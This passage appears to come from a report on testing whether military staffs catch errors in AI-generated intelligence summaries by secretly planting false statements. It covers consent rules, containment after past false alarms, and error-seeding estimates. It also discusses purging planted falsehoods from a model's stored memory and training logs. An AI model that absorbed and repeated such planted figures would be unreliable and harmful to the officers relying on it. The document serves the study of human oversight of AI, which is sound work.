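A staff that learns to distrust its model may start rejecting correct statements. Results from visual search experiments conflict on how likely this is. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues repeated the method with Ts and Ls and found no such increase. Wolfe's result may be the better guide for a staff, because a statement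 in an intelligence summary can remain doubtful after several minutes' work, while a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it.

The invented figures for Staff A give an estimate of the extra checking time. Suppose a drill moves the staff from the middle row of the earlier table back to the first, so that it catches 70% of errors in ordinary work instead of 49%, but challenges 5% of correct statements instead of 1.4%. In a daily summary with two false statements and 198 true ones, it would catch about 0.4 more errors a day and raise about seven more false alarms. At ten minutes per challenge, the staff would spend about three more hours checking for each additional error it caught.

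Officers may also learn to beat the test instead of checking the facts. Airport screeners have reported sometimes spotting projected threats because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners who concentrate on such flaws could miss real threats. Staff officers might similarly learn that controllers like to plant rocket battalions, or hear from the previous shift that the bridge figure is false. A commander could put the best readers on duty in a week when a drill is likely. Controllers can make such tricks less useful by replacing the planted errors after each exercise and varying their types.

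If officers moved to unmonitored AI tools, it would be harder to detect, because those tools leave no record in the headquarters' logs. A sudden drop in use of the approved model after a drill would be a warning sign, but it could equally mean that officers have gone back to reading the original reports. Besides warning officers about such tools in the debriefing, controllers could use an anonymous survey to ask what they now use and why.

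### The proposed randomised trial

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance on AI. At least 150 or so medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One randomly assigned group would work without AI, and a second would receive AI advice prepared in advance. A third would get the same advice, but the researchers would make it wrong on one or two unscored questions. Afterwards, they would tell these students how they had done on those questions. An optional fourth group would see the altered advice but get no feedback, which would show whether the false advice changes behaviour by itself.

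The researchers would count the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it, and check whether the drill reduced that number. They would also compare total scores. If the drilled group scored lower than the group with ordinary AI advice, its members might have become too suspicious and rejected good answers.

The first measure is noisy because even if the AI had no effect on any question, the group without it would do better on nearly half of them by chance. A more direct test would give both AI groups the same several wrong answers near the end and count how many students followed them. The trial would also last only an hour, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasts until the next month.

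It is unclear whether anyone has run this trial since Hunter and colleagues proposed it. The closest completed experiment, by Manzey and colleagues, also randomly assigned people to see an early failure and tested them on a later one. It didn't use a language model, and its participants were engineering students working alone.

A version for staffs would need many more people. To detect whether a drill raises the catch rate from 70% to 85% a month later, organisers would need about 33 teams with the drill and 33 without. This assumes ten planted errors per team, the within-staff correlation of 0.2 used earlier, and the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection. At six officers per team, that is nearly 400 people. A staff college would probably have to collect the results over several courses and keep each class from telling the next which errors were planted.

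## When is it acceptable to deceive a staff, and how is the false material contained?

Organisers can defend deceiving a staff if they couldn't answer the same question with an announced test and if the results can't harm anyone's career. US rules leave commanders fairly free to do this when training a unit, but restrict researchers much more. Organisers also have to keep the false material inside the exercise, because tests and drills can alarm people who were never meant to be involved, as happened in the United States in 1979, 2014 and 2018.

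### The arguments on each side

Controllers can't test whether an officer will catch a false bridge limit if the officer already knows it is false. They could announce that a summary contains errors without identifying them, but that would measure how well a staff checks when it knows there are errors to find, and the analyst in the 2026 ship incident had no such warning.

Controllers also routinely deceive staffs during exercises. They report that an intact bridge is down, play villagers who lie, and use a feint to draw the reserves to the wrong flank. Commanders don't ask the intelligence section to consent to each deception.

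Officers expect an enemy to mislead them, and learning to cope with that is part of their job, but the AI model comes from their own headquarters, which has told them to use it. An officer who learns that the organisers doctored its output may wonder what else they have doctored. Officers also can't leave an exercise the way a volunteer can leave a laboratory study, and the superior who hears that they missed an error may also write their next appraisal.

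The objection about the tool is weaker if the headquarters has warned officers that language models fabricate, because a planted fabrication is then an example of a danger they were told about. The objection is much stronger if a controller has vouched for the summary. Telling officers to "use it as you would in operations" conceals the planted errors without lying about the model. Telling them "we have verified this version against the sources" is a lie, and it would also spoil the test, because an officer who believed it would be relying on a superior's word and not on the machine.

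### Does general consent solve the problem?

One reply to these objections is to ask officers beforehand for general consent to deception, without telling them what it will be. According to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a discussion of psychologists' ethical principles from 1982, the basic difficulty with deceiving people in research is that they might have refused to take part had they known the truth. General consent gives them a chance to refuse, and US research rules accept it for some harmless experiments.

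The wording of a consent form affects what officers think they are agreeing to. Someone who signs a form about "exercises that may contain misleading information" probably expects that information to come from the enemy in the exercise. A fair form would say that it may come from software supplied by the officer's own headquarters, and would state who will see the results and when the officer will learn what was false.

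A more exact form gives officers more warning, though signing it earlier can reduce this effect. Suppose officers sign a form that covers a year, during which they read 250 daily summaries, five of which contain planted errors. The form tells them only that any given summary has a 2% chance of containing planted errors. If they instead sign the same form at 05:30 and the summary arrives at 06:00, they will know what to look for.

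Letting officers refuse is harder to arrange. If five of the six officers in a section agree, the sixth will feel pressure to join them, even without pressure from a superior. The section also shares one summary, so controllers can't plant errors for five officers and spare the sixth. At a staff college, they could move that officer to a team whose summary has no planted errors, but in a command-post exercise they would have to take the officer off the shift, which the whole section would notice.

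Organisers can also explain the entire design to similar officers who won't take part, and ask whether they would object to being deceived in this way. If 18 out of 20 wouldn't object, most participants would probably have agreed too. But these answers aren't consent from the participants, and they don't protect any participants who would have objected.

General consent is therefore worth having, but it isn't enough on its own to justify the deception. An officer who signed because everyone else did needs other protection, and the most useful is a guarantee that promotion boards won't learn of any errors the officer missed.

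### Training, system testing or research?

The federal rules on research with human subjects are in Part 219 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). They define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation done for that purpose count as research. A person becomes a human subject if, among other things, a researcher gathers information about them by manipulating their surroundings. Changing "40 tonnes" to "60 tonnes" in a summary and logging who notices would meet that condition.

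The regulations exclude authorised operational activities in support of defence or intelligence missions, and each agency decides which activities those are. The exclusion is so wide that an organiser might try to fit almost anything into it. But when heads of departments judge what the regulations cover, their judgement must be consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research.

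The Pentagon adds its own requirements in DoD Instruction 3216.02. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the version in force since 25 July 2025. Operational testing doesn't count as research on human subjects. Nor does an evaluation designed solely to assess the performance of a Pentagon programme, provided that only the officials who run or oversee the programme use the results. The same planted error can therefore fall under different rules:

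| Purpose | Example | Consent and ethics review | Debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A commander plants errors so that the division's own staff will learn to check better | The research rules require neither | Needed for the training to work |
| System testing | Testers try the chatbot with ordinary users under realistic combat conditions | The research rules require neither, if the event meets the legal definition of operational testing | Needed to correct false beliefs and explain users' errors |
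| Programme evaluation | The office that runs the chatbot programme checks how well staffs catch its errors, for its own use | The research rules require neither | The same |
| Research | A staff college randomly assigns teams to clean or faulty summaries and publishes the results | An official exemption, or a review board's approval and normally consent | Psychologists' ethical standards require it |

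How an exercise is classified depends more on the organisers' intentions than on its name. If a psychologist helps to design a command-post exercise in order to publish a general finding, the exercise includes research even if the organisers call it training. US law defines operational testing as a field test of equipment under realistic combat conditions, so a two-hour vignette in a classroom wouldn't qualify.

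According to Michigan State University, only designated federal officials may decide whether an activity conducted by the Pentagon is research on human subjects or is exempt. Organisers should get that decision in writing before they plant anything, because they can't ask for advance consent once the exercise is over.

Researchers can still learn from exercises run for training. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts later analysis of existing records if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the participants, and don't contact or re-identify them. An army could pool anonymous records from ten exercises this way. But the exercises would have different errors, deadlines and workloads, which the army could not change afterward.

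### What the research rules permit

Some new experiments are also exempt. The most relevant exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who have agreed to take part. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. If the researcher misleads participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the participants must have agreed in advance to being unaware or misled, which is general consent of the kind described above.

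A two-hour vignette with anonymous scores could plausibly meet these conditions. A three-day exercise is not brief, and a major may well be embarrassed if colleagues see him send tanks over a weak bridge. The exemption also covers information from written or spoken responses and recordings. An official would have to decide whether it extends to logs of which files an officer opened.

Another exemption covers normal educational practices in schools and colleges, including comparisons of teaching methods. A staff college could try to use it to compare a course that includes planted errors with one that doesn't, but it would be hard to persuade the official that secretly falsifying a student's source material is a normal educational practice.

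An institutional review board examines the risks to participants in any experiment without an exemption. The board has at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution and at least one with mainly non-scientific concerns. In civilian research, the board can sometimes waive consent if the risk is low and the study would be impracticable otherwise. Section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code makes this much harder for Pentagon-funded research. It forbids research on a person as an experimental subject without advance consent, and allows waivers only for work on medical products. A randomised trial of planted errors probably falls under the ban, so its organisers should plan to obtain general consent.

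The Pentagon's instruction also has rules meant to keep rank from influencing the decision to take part. Superiors may not influence subordinates to join a study, and may not be present when researchers recruit them or ask for consent. If the study carries more than minimal risk and researchers recruit people in groups, the board must appoint an impartial ombudsperson to attend. Consent forms must mention any risk of an officer losing a security clearance or other privileged access. The researcher still needs the command's approval to run the study.

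Michigan State University notes that the standard for minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of ordinary civilian life, excluding the dangers service members face on duty. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss an officer's embarrassment as trivial just because soldiers face far worse.

### The psychologists' standard and the debriefing

Psychologists who help run a study must also follow the American Psychological Association's standard on deception. It allows them to deceive participants only if the study has significant scientific, educational or applied value and can't feasibly be done without deception. They may never deceive participants about anything reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and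 let participants withdraw their data. The association was still revising its ethics code in August 2026, according to its convention programme, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. If the organisers want to know how well officers can check, or whether they can reach the engineers' report in time, they can announce the test and deceive nobody. To find out how often errors get past officers on an ordinary night, they could audit finished products for the model's natural errors. This also avoids deception, but natural errors are rare, so the audit would be slow, and auditors would miss errors that their own sources didn't expose. Anyone proposing an unannounced test should explain why such an audit wouldn't be enough.

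The rule on when to debrief causes problems when teams take the same test one after another. If Team A learns on Monday that the bridge figure was false, Team B may hear about it before its own test on Tuesday. The standard allows researchers to wait until the end of data collection, but a study that runs over several college courses might then leave some officers misinformed for a year. It is better to debrief every team on the day it finishes and give later teams different errors of similar difficulty.

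Withdrawal can distort the results because the teams that did worst have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose ten teams catch an average of 14 out of 20 errors, or 70%, and two of them catch only six each. If those two withdraw, the average for the other eight is 16, or 80%. Researchers shouldn't pressure anyone to stay, but they should report how many teams withdrew. Anonymity should also keep withdrawals down, because people will worry less about a score that can't be traced to them.

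In a useful debriefing, controllers first tell officers that they planted errors and why they didn't announce it. They then go through every planted error, giving the correct fact and the document that proves it. They include the errors the staff caught, because an officer who remembers challenging the bridge limit may forget a month later which figure was right. Officers who left at a shift change need the same information, so controllers should check off names.

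The choice of error also affects how much damage a poor debriefing can do. A false claim about the fictional River Orlen is harmless outside the exercise, but if controllers plant a false range for a real missile, an officer who misses the debriefing may carry it into a real plan. Errors about fictional places and units are safer, and the staff can check them just as well if the exercise files include the relevant documents.

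### Should a missed error count against an officer?

In Hunter and colleagues' reliance drill, anyone who misses an error gets a warning. Under a no-blame scheme, the organizers would instead record the result for the staff as a whole, tell each officer privately what they missed, and withhold names from anyone who writes appraisals.

One reason to prefer the no-blame scheme is that an officer's score depends partly on luck. Suppose 100 officers would each catch 70% of errors in the long run, and an army warns anyone who misses five or more of ten planted errors. Even if every catch is independent, about 15 officers will get a warning through bad luck alone.

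Fear of punishment can also lead officers to hide errors. An officer who passes on a wrong bridge figure at 07:00 and notices at 08:30 can still stop the movement order by admitting the mistake. But if the mistake will go into an appraisal, the officer has a reason to correct the file quietly and hope that nobody used it. American aviation has long addressed this problem by generally waiving the penalty for pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system. The staffs could use a similar arrangement for both planted errors and natural ones, which matter more.

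Commanders may fairly reply that an officer who signs for a summary without reading it deserves some consequence, but missing an error is different from falsely certifying a check. If an officer ticks a box marked "compared with the engineers' report" and the log has no record of anyone opening the report, the problem is honesty. In a training exercise, an army could exclude false certification from the no-blame promise, as long as it tells everyone beforehand. In research, using the data for discipline would break the promise on which people agreed to take part.

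Scoring individuals also raises legal and ethical problems. The exemption for benign interventions is easier to obtain if participants can't readily be identified, or if disclosure couldn't damage their reputation or employability. If neither is true, a review board has to assess how their privacy is protected. The psychologists' code lets researchers study factors in an organisation's effectiveness without consent only if confidentiality is protected and nobody's employability is at risk, so it doesn't cover scores that could reach a promotion board.

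Scoring the staff as a whole doesn't protect the commander, because each headquarters has only one. A report that names the 3rd Division as the worst of ten in effect scores its commander. Organisers can give each headquarters its own result and show higher command only the combined results for all the headquarters, which gives commanders less reason to try to beat the test.

### Three times a test or drill got out

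On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, reported an attack, and someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to telephone the president when the warning turned out to be false.

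Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because the source was software that simulated a Soviet attack. The U.S. Space Force similarly describes a scheduled test of new warning software, in which a simulated Third World War was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the test data was "inadvertently fed into the online missile warning computers". NORAD (1980) gave the investigation to a board like those for aircraft accidents, and the board's testing and analysis took four months.

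NORAD had been testing software on its live system, and simulated missiles had appeared on the real screens even though a backup was called "off-line." NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test facility, a working equivalent of the live system at another site.

GAO describes a different failure in June 1980. NORAD used to test its communication lines by sending out attack warnings that normally listed zero missiles. A faulty component replaced the zeros with other numbers, so command posts received warnings of a mass attack. NORAD changed its line tests to a format that didn't resemble a warning, and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Exercise controllers can't use the first remedy, because planted errors have to look like the model's usual work. They therefore depend more heavily on keeping the errors apart from live systems and monitoring what leaves the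 exercise.

The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 began with an unannounced drill. At the state's emergency management agency, a night supervisor pretended to be calling from US Pacific Command and played a recording to the incoming day shift. The Federal Communications Commission found that the recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal sent a live warning to phones across the state, and later claimed to have believed the attack was real.

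Staff sent tests and real alerts from the same place in the software, which showed the same confirmation prompt for both. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and wasn't supervising it. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one. Each fault would have been easy to fix the day before.

In the 2014 case, a US Army commander sent a small group of employees a fake email to see who would fall for it. The email warned of a security breach at the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement scheme for federal employees, and urged recipients to log in. The Washington Post reported that the recipients forwarded it to thousands of people at the Defense Department, the FBI and other agencies. Worried savers telephoned the plan, whose managers knew nothing about the test and took nearly three weeks to trace the email to the Army.

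People forwarded the email because they wanted to help, and the same impulse can cause problems in a planted-error exercise. An officer who spots a fictitious rocket battalion in the model's output ought to warn colleagues. But if the warning reaches a real headquarters that uses the same model, people there may stop using it because of an error the controllers planted.

### Keeping the false material inside

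The first barrier is an exercise network with no connection to live message systems. Controllers should test it before the exercise by trying to send a harmless message out by every route officers could use, including email, shared folders, printers and the chatbot. Staff accounts on the exercise network shouldn't be able to open real files, and live accounts shouldn't be able to open exercise files. Staff could still pass false material on by telephone, so controllers need to warn neighbouring headquarters and the model's support desk that an exercise is under way, though they don't have to mention the planted errors. Someone at each organisation whose name or system appears in the material should also know whom to call, which the retirement plan's managers didn't know in 2014.

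Every page header and file name should carry the usual "EXERCISE" label. The label doesn't reveal which statements are false, because it applies to true and false statements alike. Controllers should also remove phrases such as "this is not a drill" from the material, since someone may see or hear only part of it.

Controllers can keep track of each planted error without revealing it to the staff by storing a hidden identifier in the file's properties or recording the exact sentence in a separate index. Neither method will find the new copy if an officer retypes a false bridge limit on a slide. Controllers can search for the text instead, which works best when the error contains an unusual name. A search for "14th Rocket Battalion" will find most copies of that error, but a search for a bridge limit of "60 tonnes" may also return unrelated fuel loads. Controllers have to trace errors like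 the bridge limit through the documents by hand.

The register brings all this together. At least two controllers should have access to it, so that one person's illness doesn't leave false statements in circulation, and they should keep it off the staff's network. The entry for the bridge error in the Orlen exercise might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | ORLEN-07 |
| Planted statement | The Orlen bridge can bear 60 tonnes |
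| True statement and evidence | 40 tonnes, in the engineers' report |
| Released | 06:00, to the intelligence section |
| First decision affected | 10:00, the movement order |
| Latest correction | 11:30, by a telephone call from the "engineers", before the tanks set off |
| Full disclosure | 18:00, at the debriefing |
| Copies found | The movement order, two briefing slides, the evening summary, one saved chat |
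| Closed | Two controllers sign after correcting or removing every copy |

The correction and the disclosure are separate messages because the engineers' call can stay within the exercise scenario. Controllers should write both before the exercise rather than improvise them as the Hawaiian officials did. If the exercise runs late, the disclosure deadline should still hold unless the person who approved the deception agrees in writing to move it.

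Any controller or participant should be able to use a stop word if something unplanned goes wrong, and everyone should learn it at the start with the other safety rules. British and Commonwealth forces already say "no duff" on exercises to show that a message concerns a real emergency. A stop word for false material would also require the staff to stop acting on the exercise's products, and controllers to immediately send a list of corrections to everyone who might have received a planted error. Using it would ruin the test, so the organisers have to promise that nobody will be penalised for using it by mistake.

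The reliance drill includes a similar power. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly time drills to avoid medical emergencies, and that some doctors could suspend all drills if the risk seemed too high. In their email example, the system could also stop doctors from sending anything during a drill. The equivalent for a staff is to block the release of any product outside the exercise until controllers have checked it against the register.

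After the debriefing, controllers have to remove the false statements from every product that contains them, including maps, slides, spreadsheets and officers' notebooks. The formal documents are easy to correct, but a planner may have saved a chart of the crossing in a personal folder, and a lessons-learned report may quote the wrong limit as background. Officers can help find these copies once they know which statements were false.

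The organisers also need to search the model's stored data for the false material. Many chatbots save past conversations, keep notes about their users, or look up documents in a shared collection before answering. If the doctored summary stays in that collection, the model could repeat the bridge limit months later and cite the summary as its source, which would make the false figure look better supported than an ordinary fabrication. A developer might also use the exercise's chat logs to train a later model, so the organisers should arrange beforehand to have them excluded.

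The most reliable cleanup is to restore the whole system from a copy saved before the exercise, rather than delete items one at a time. Controllers can then query the restored model about each entry in the register, such as how much weight the Orlen bridge can bear. A wrong answer suggests that false material survived, but a correct one is weaker evidence that none did, since the answer might change if the question were worded differently, so controllers should also search the stored files directly. Researchers may need one copy of the doctored summary for their records, and it should go into a locked archive that no model can read.

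### Live nuclear command

Hunter and colleagues consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user in nuclear command and control, so they would allow a drill there only in a dedicated training environment. They set the same limit in their example of military command-and-control operators.

For other work, Hunter and colleagues tie the acceptable level of realism to the organisers' confidence that they can end a drill before it causes serious harm. Nuclear warning fails that test because officials may have only minutes to decide, and they can't take back a launch. Even with a stop word, controllers would have to reach everyone who had seen the false warning before any of them acted on it, and a more realistic result isn't worth the risk that they fail.

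The 1979 false alarm supports the exclusion, but it also shows that a training environment is safe only if it is separate from live systems. NORAD's engineers weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a false warning from their simulation reached the president's adviser. A planted-error exercise for nuclear staffs would need its own computers and communication lines, like those in the facility NORAD built afterwards, and no link to live systems that someone could open by mistake.

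The same reasoning rules out planting errors in live targeting, missile defence or ship boardings. Other live staff work is less dangerous, and a false line in a draft training schedule might do no harm if the system blocked the schedule's release. But staffs reuse one another's documents, and a controller can't always tell which drafts somebody will copy into an order. Until armies have shown in isolated exercises that they can find every copy of a planted error, they have little reason to plant one in a working headquarters.

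## What does a score say about errors nobody planted?

A staff that catches 70% of planted errors will catch about 70% of the model's own errors only if both kinds are equally easy for it to find. Software engineers have tested this assumption on computer programs, and it sometimes fails badly. Even when it holds, the score describes one staff using one model under one workload, and it covers only errors that someone could have disproved.

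### Error seeding

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed a similar method for software errors, called error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, describes the procedure. Someone adds known errors to a program, and a programmer who doesn't know what they are searches for errors. The share of planted errors the programmer finds is an estimate of the share of natural errors found.

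In a staff exercise, controllers would add 20 planted errors to a draft and leave the model's own errors in. If the staff catches 14 of the planted errors and 7 natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is

7 × 20/14 = 10

so about 3 remain. With so few errors, chance alone gives a 95% interval of 7 to 20 natural errors, or between none and 13 remaining. If two of the seven "natural errors" turn out to be true statements, the estimate falls from 10 to about 7. The Orlen summary wouldn't work for this purpose, since its auditors removed the natural errors they found before the exercise.

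The calculation assumes that natural errors are as likely to be caught as planted ones. If they are only half as likely, the staff caught 35% of them instead of 70%, and the estimate is 7/0.35 = 20 natural errors, with 13 remaining. If they are a quarter more likely, the estimate is 8, with 1 remaining. The exercise can't show which of these is right, because the staff's result is the same in all three cases. Measuring the difference would require a full list of the natural errors, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

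One improvement in the 1977 report is to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each level. This invented breakdown has the same totals as before, 14 planted errors and 7 natural ones:

| Difficulty | Planted | Planted and caught | Natural and caught | Estimated natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Hard | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
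| Total | 20 | 14 | 7 | 12 |

Now five natural errors remain instead of three, and four of them are hard. But the estimated total of hard errors depends on a single catch. If the staff had caught two hard planted errors instead of one, that total would drop from 5 to 2.5. The same problem can arise with far more data. In one of the report's worked examples, a programmer finds 580 errors but none of the 200 hard ones, so there is no estimate for hard errors.

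A variant that the report credits to M. Hyman needs no planted errors. Two people search the same program independently, and the errors that both find serve as the tagged fish. The two auditors of the Orlen draft, who found seven natural errors between them, could use this method to check their own work. If one found six and the other five, with four in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5/4 = 7.5, so they probably missed one error or none.

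That estimate will be too high if one auditor concentrates on numbers and the other on sources, because their lists will overlap less. It will be too low if some errors are so hard that neither auditor has much chance of finding them, because it then covers only the easier errors.

### How planted and natural bugs compare

*An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (Knight and Ammann, 1985) reports an early test of the assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job, made 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors could be extremely hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, which summarises the experiment, cites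 this as support for the assumption. The support is weak, because two sets of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ greatly on average. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, so sorting planted errors by type doesn't make them interchangeable.

A planted error occasionally corrected a natural one, and this could happen in a staff exercise too. If the model has written 44 tanks where the reports add up to 34, and a controller who thinks 44 is correct changes it to 34 to plant an error, the answer key will list a true statement as an error.

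Two later studies found differences in opposite directions. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared 38 real faults from a European Space Agency program with about 130 that ten people had put into seven small programs by hand, trying to be realistic. The handmade faults were harder to detect than the real ones. Faults that software had generated by simple rules, such as deleting a statement or swapping a plus for a minus, were about as hard to detect as the real ones. The real and handmade faults came from different programs, though, which may explain part of the gap.

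In the 2021 paper *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues reported that planted bugs were much easier to find than natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash, for more than 80 years of computer time. In two of the programs, a database and a network analyser, the fuzzers found 83 of 132 planted bugs and none of the 46 known natural ones. Error seeding would have given an estimate of 0 × 132/83, or no natural bugs. The planted bugs were probably easier to find because they lay close to code that the program runs almost every time, while the natural ones were in rarely used parts. Controllers could make the same mistake by planting every error in a summary's opening paragraphs when the model's own errors are mostly in the annexes.

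Computers ran the tests in all these studies, so the results can't show how much easier or harder a planted error is for an officer to catch than a natural one. They do show that trying to make planted errors realistic isn't enough to make them equally difficult. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" but says an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess, and it recommends combining estimates derived in different ways. For the staff that caught 14 planted errors and 7 natural ones, it would be more honest to report that "between 1 and 13 natural errors remain, depending on their difficulty" than that "3 remain".

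### From a catch rate to errors per day

A commander usually wants to know how many errors get through in normal work. If the model writes 500 statements a day and 4% are wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. A staff that catches 70% of them lets 6 through, while one that catches 40% lets 12 through. The staff in the scoring example voiced doubts about 70% of the planted errors but removed only 40% of them from every product, so the risk estimate for that staff should use 40%.

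The calculation also assumes that the planted errors have the same mix of types as the model's own. Suppose a staff catches 85% of wrong numbers but only 10% of inferences stated as fact. If a test plants 16 wrong numbers and 4 such inferences, the staff catches 14 of the 20 on average, or 70%. If the model's real errors are half wrong numbers and half inferences, the same staff catches 9.5 of 20 on average, or about 48%, and misses 10 or 11 errors each day instead of 6. Controllers can correct for this by auditing a sample of drafts to estimate how many errors of each type the model makes, then multiplying each count by the catch rate for that type.

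Missing six errors a day may be tolerable if they are misspelt village names. If one in ten of them would change a decision, the staff is missing about four such errors a week, and the commander can compare that with the time the model saves. This estimate is optimistic because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer (the prevalence effect), and they are rarer in daily work than in an exercise where one statement in ten is false.

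### When the figure expires

A catch rate goes out of date when the model, the interface, the staff or the tempo of work changes. A new model may make different mistakes, which the old planted errors no longer represent. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, a method of generating arithmetic errors often produced the exact mistakes that two models made, but it matched one model better than the other. It gave the model's actual error a probability above 15% in 70% of one model's solutions, but in only 30% of the other's.

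An interface change can alter how long a check takes. If an update removes the link from each statement to its source, officers will check fewer statements in the same time, even though neither they nor the model has changed.

Officers change posts, and the one who always read the engineers' reports may leave within months. Officers who stay can also get worse at checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, because they practise less. An intelligence section that has let a model read its reports for a year may no longer notice when an enemy battalion is reported in the wrong place.

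Practice with planted errors could raise a staff's score without making the staff much safer. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a large collection of planted errors in reviews of scientific papers. A small language model trained on these errors was better at finding other planted errors than much larger models without that training. This result can't show whether the training would also help with errors nobody planted, and neither could a staff's rising scores over ten exercises.

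When tempo rises, the number of missed errors can grow faster than the number of statements. Suppose a staff has time to check 350 of the 500 daily statements, chooses them at random and finds every error in the ones it checks. It catches 14 of the 20 errors, or 70%, and misses 6. In a crisis the model produces 1,000 statements a day with 40 errors, but the staff still checks only 350, so it catches 14 errors and misses 26. The number of statements has doubled, while missed errors have more than quadrupled. A staff that checked the most important statements first would do better, at least on the errors that matter most.

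A score should therefore be reported with the conditions under which it holds: the model version, the interface, the share of officers who took part and are still in post, and the number of statements a day. When one of these changes substantially, controllers can repeat the test with new errors of similar difficulty.

### What an exercise leaves out

The catch rate could be higher or lower in a real operation than in an exercise. Officers may check more carefully when lives depend on the result. But they may also check less carefully, because exercise controllers aren't watching and their superiors may care more about getting the report out. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A headquarters that counts reports issued per shift would reward the same behavior.

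Fatigue is more likely to make the score too high. A command-post exercise lasts days, and everybody knows when it will end, but a campaign can last months. How well a staff checks on the third day is weak evidence of how well it will check in the tenth week.

Access to sources may cause the largest gap, because a fair planted error must be one the staff can disprove in the time available. Many natural errors can't be disproved in time, since the patrol that could correct a report may be out of radio contact, or the relevant file may be on an ally's network. If a staff catches 70% of the errors it can disprove, but can disprove only 60% of those the model makes, its overall catch rate is about 42%. Of the 20 daily errors, 11 or 12 then pass instead of 6, even though the staff works as well as it did in the exercise.

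Some errors are also missing from the exercise because controllers didn't think of them. Controllers usually plant one error at a time. *OptArgus* notes that a single natural output can contain several errors that interact. For example, a model that confuses two bridges may give the wrong load limit, grid reference and access road. Officers then have three chances to notice the mistake, but the details agree with one another, which could make the output more convincing.

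The hardest errors for a score to cover are statements that the controllers themselves couldn't have disproved. An exercise always has a right answer because someone wrote the scenario, but in war it's possible that nobody on the staff's side knows how many tanks are across the river. Belikova and Rykov distinguish between being faithful to a source and being true, and an exercise mostly tests faithfulness. If the engineers measured a bridge's limit at 40 tonnes on Monday and a flood weakened it on Tuesday, a draft that gives the limit as 40 tonnes matches its source but is wrong. An officer who carefully compares the two will approve it, and the error will reach the commander even though the model didn't cause it.

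The closest evidence on whether such scores carry over to real errors comes from airports, where screeners caught fewer real prohibited items in covert tests than images of such items projected onto their screens. That comparison at least involved the same people, machines and kind of task. None of the military trials described earlier compared exercise scores with the errors the same staff later missed in real work.

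### Can a checklist replace the test?

Civilian regulators face a similar question. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army with its own intelligence chatbot doesn't have to comply, but the debate about how to test compliance is still useful to that army.

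Langer and colleagues (2025) describe two extremes in checking human oversight of AI. An inspector with a checklist might confirm that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. A planted-error exercise is a test of this second kind.

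The case for checklists is mostly practical. They are cheap and familiar, and an inspector can use the same one in many organisations. Empirical tests need specialists to design and interpret them, and it may take several studies to reach a reliable conclusion. The findings also may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues mention that sustained vigilance matters for overseeing a self-driving car, while someone who oversees a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning.

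But a completed checklist, like an officer's signature, doesn't show how many errors anyone catches. Sundell, Torkar and colleagues describe the same weakness in safety-critical software, where a company can follow every step of the relevant standard without learning how many faults remain. Article 14, for example, requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. An inspector can easily confirm the two signatures, but not what share of false matches the pair catches.

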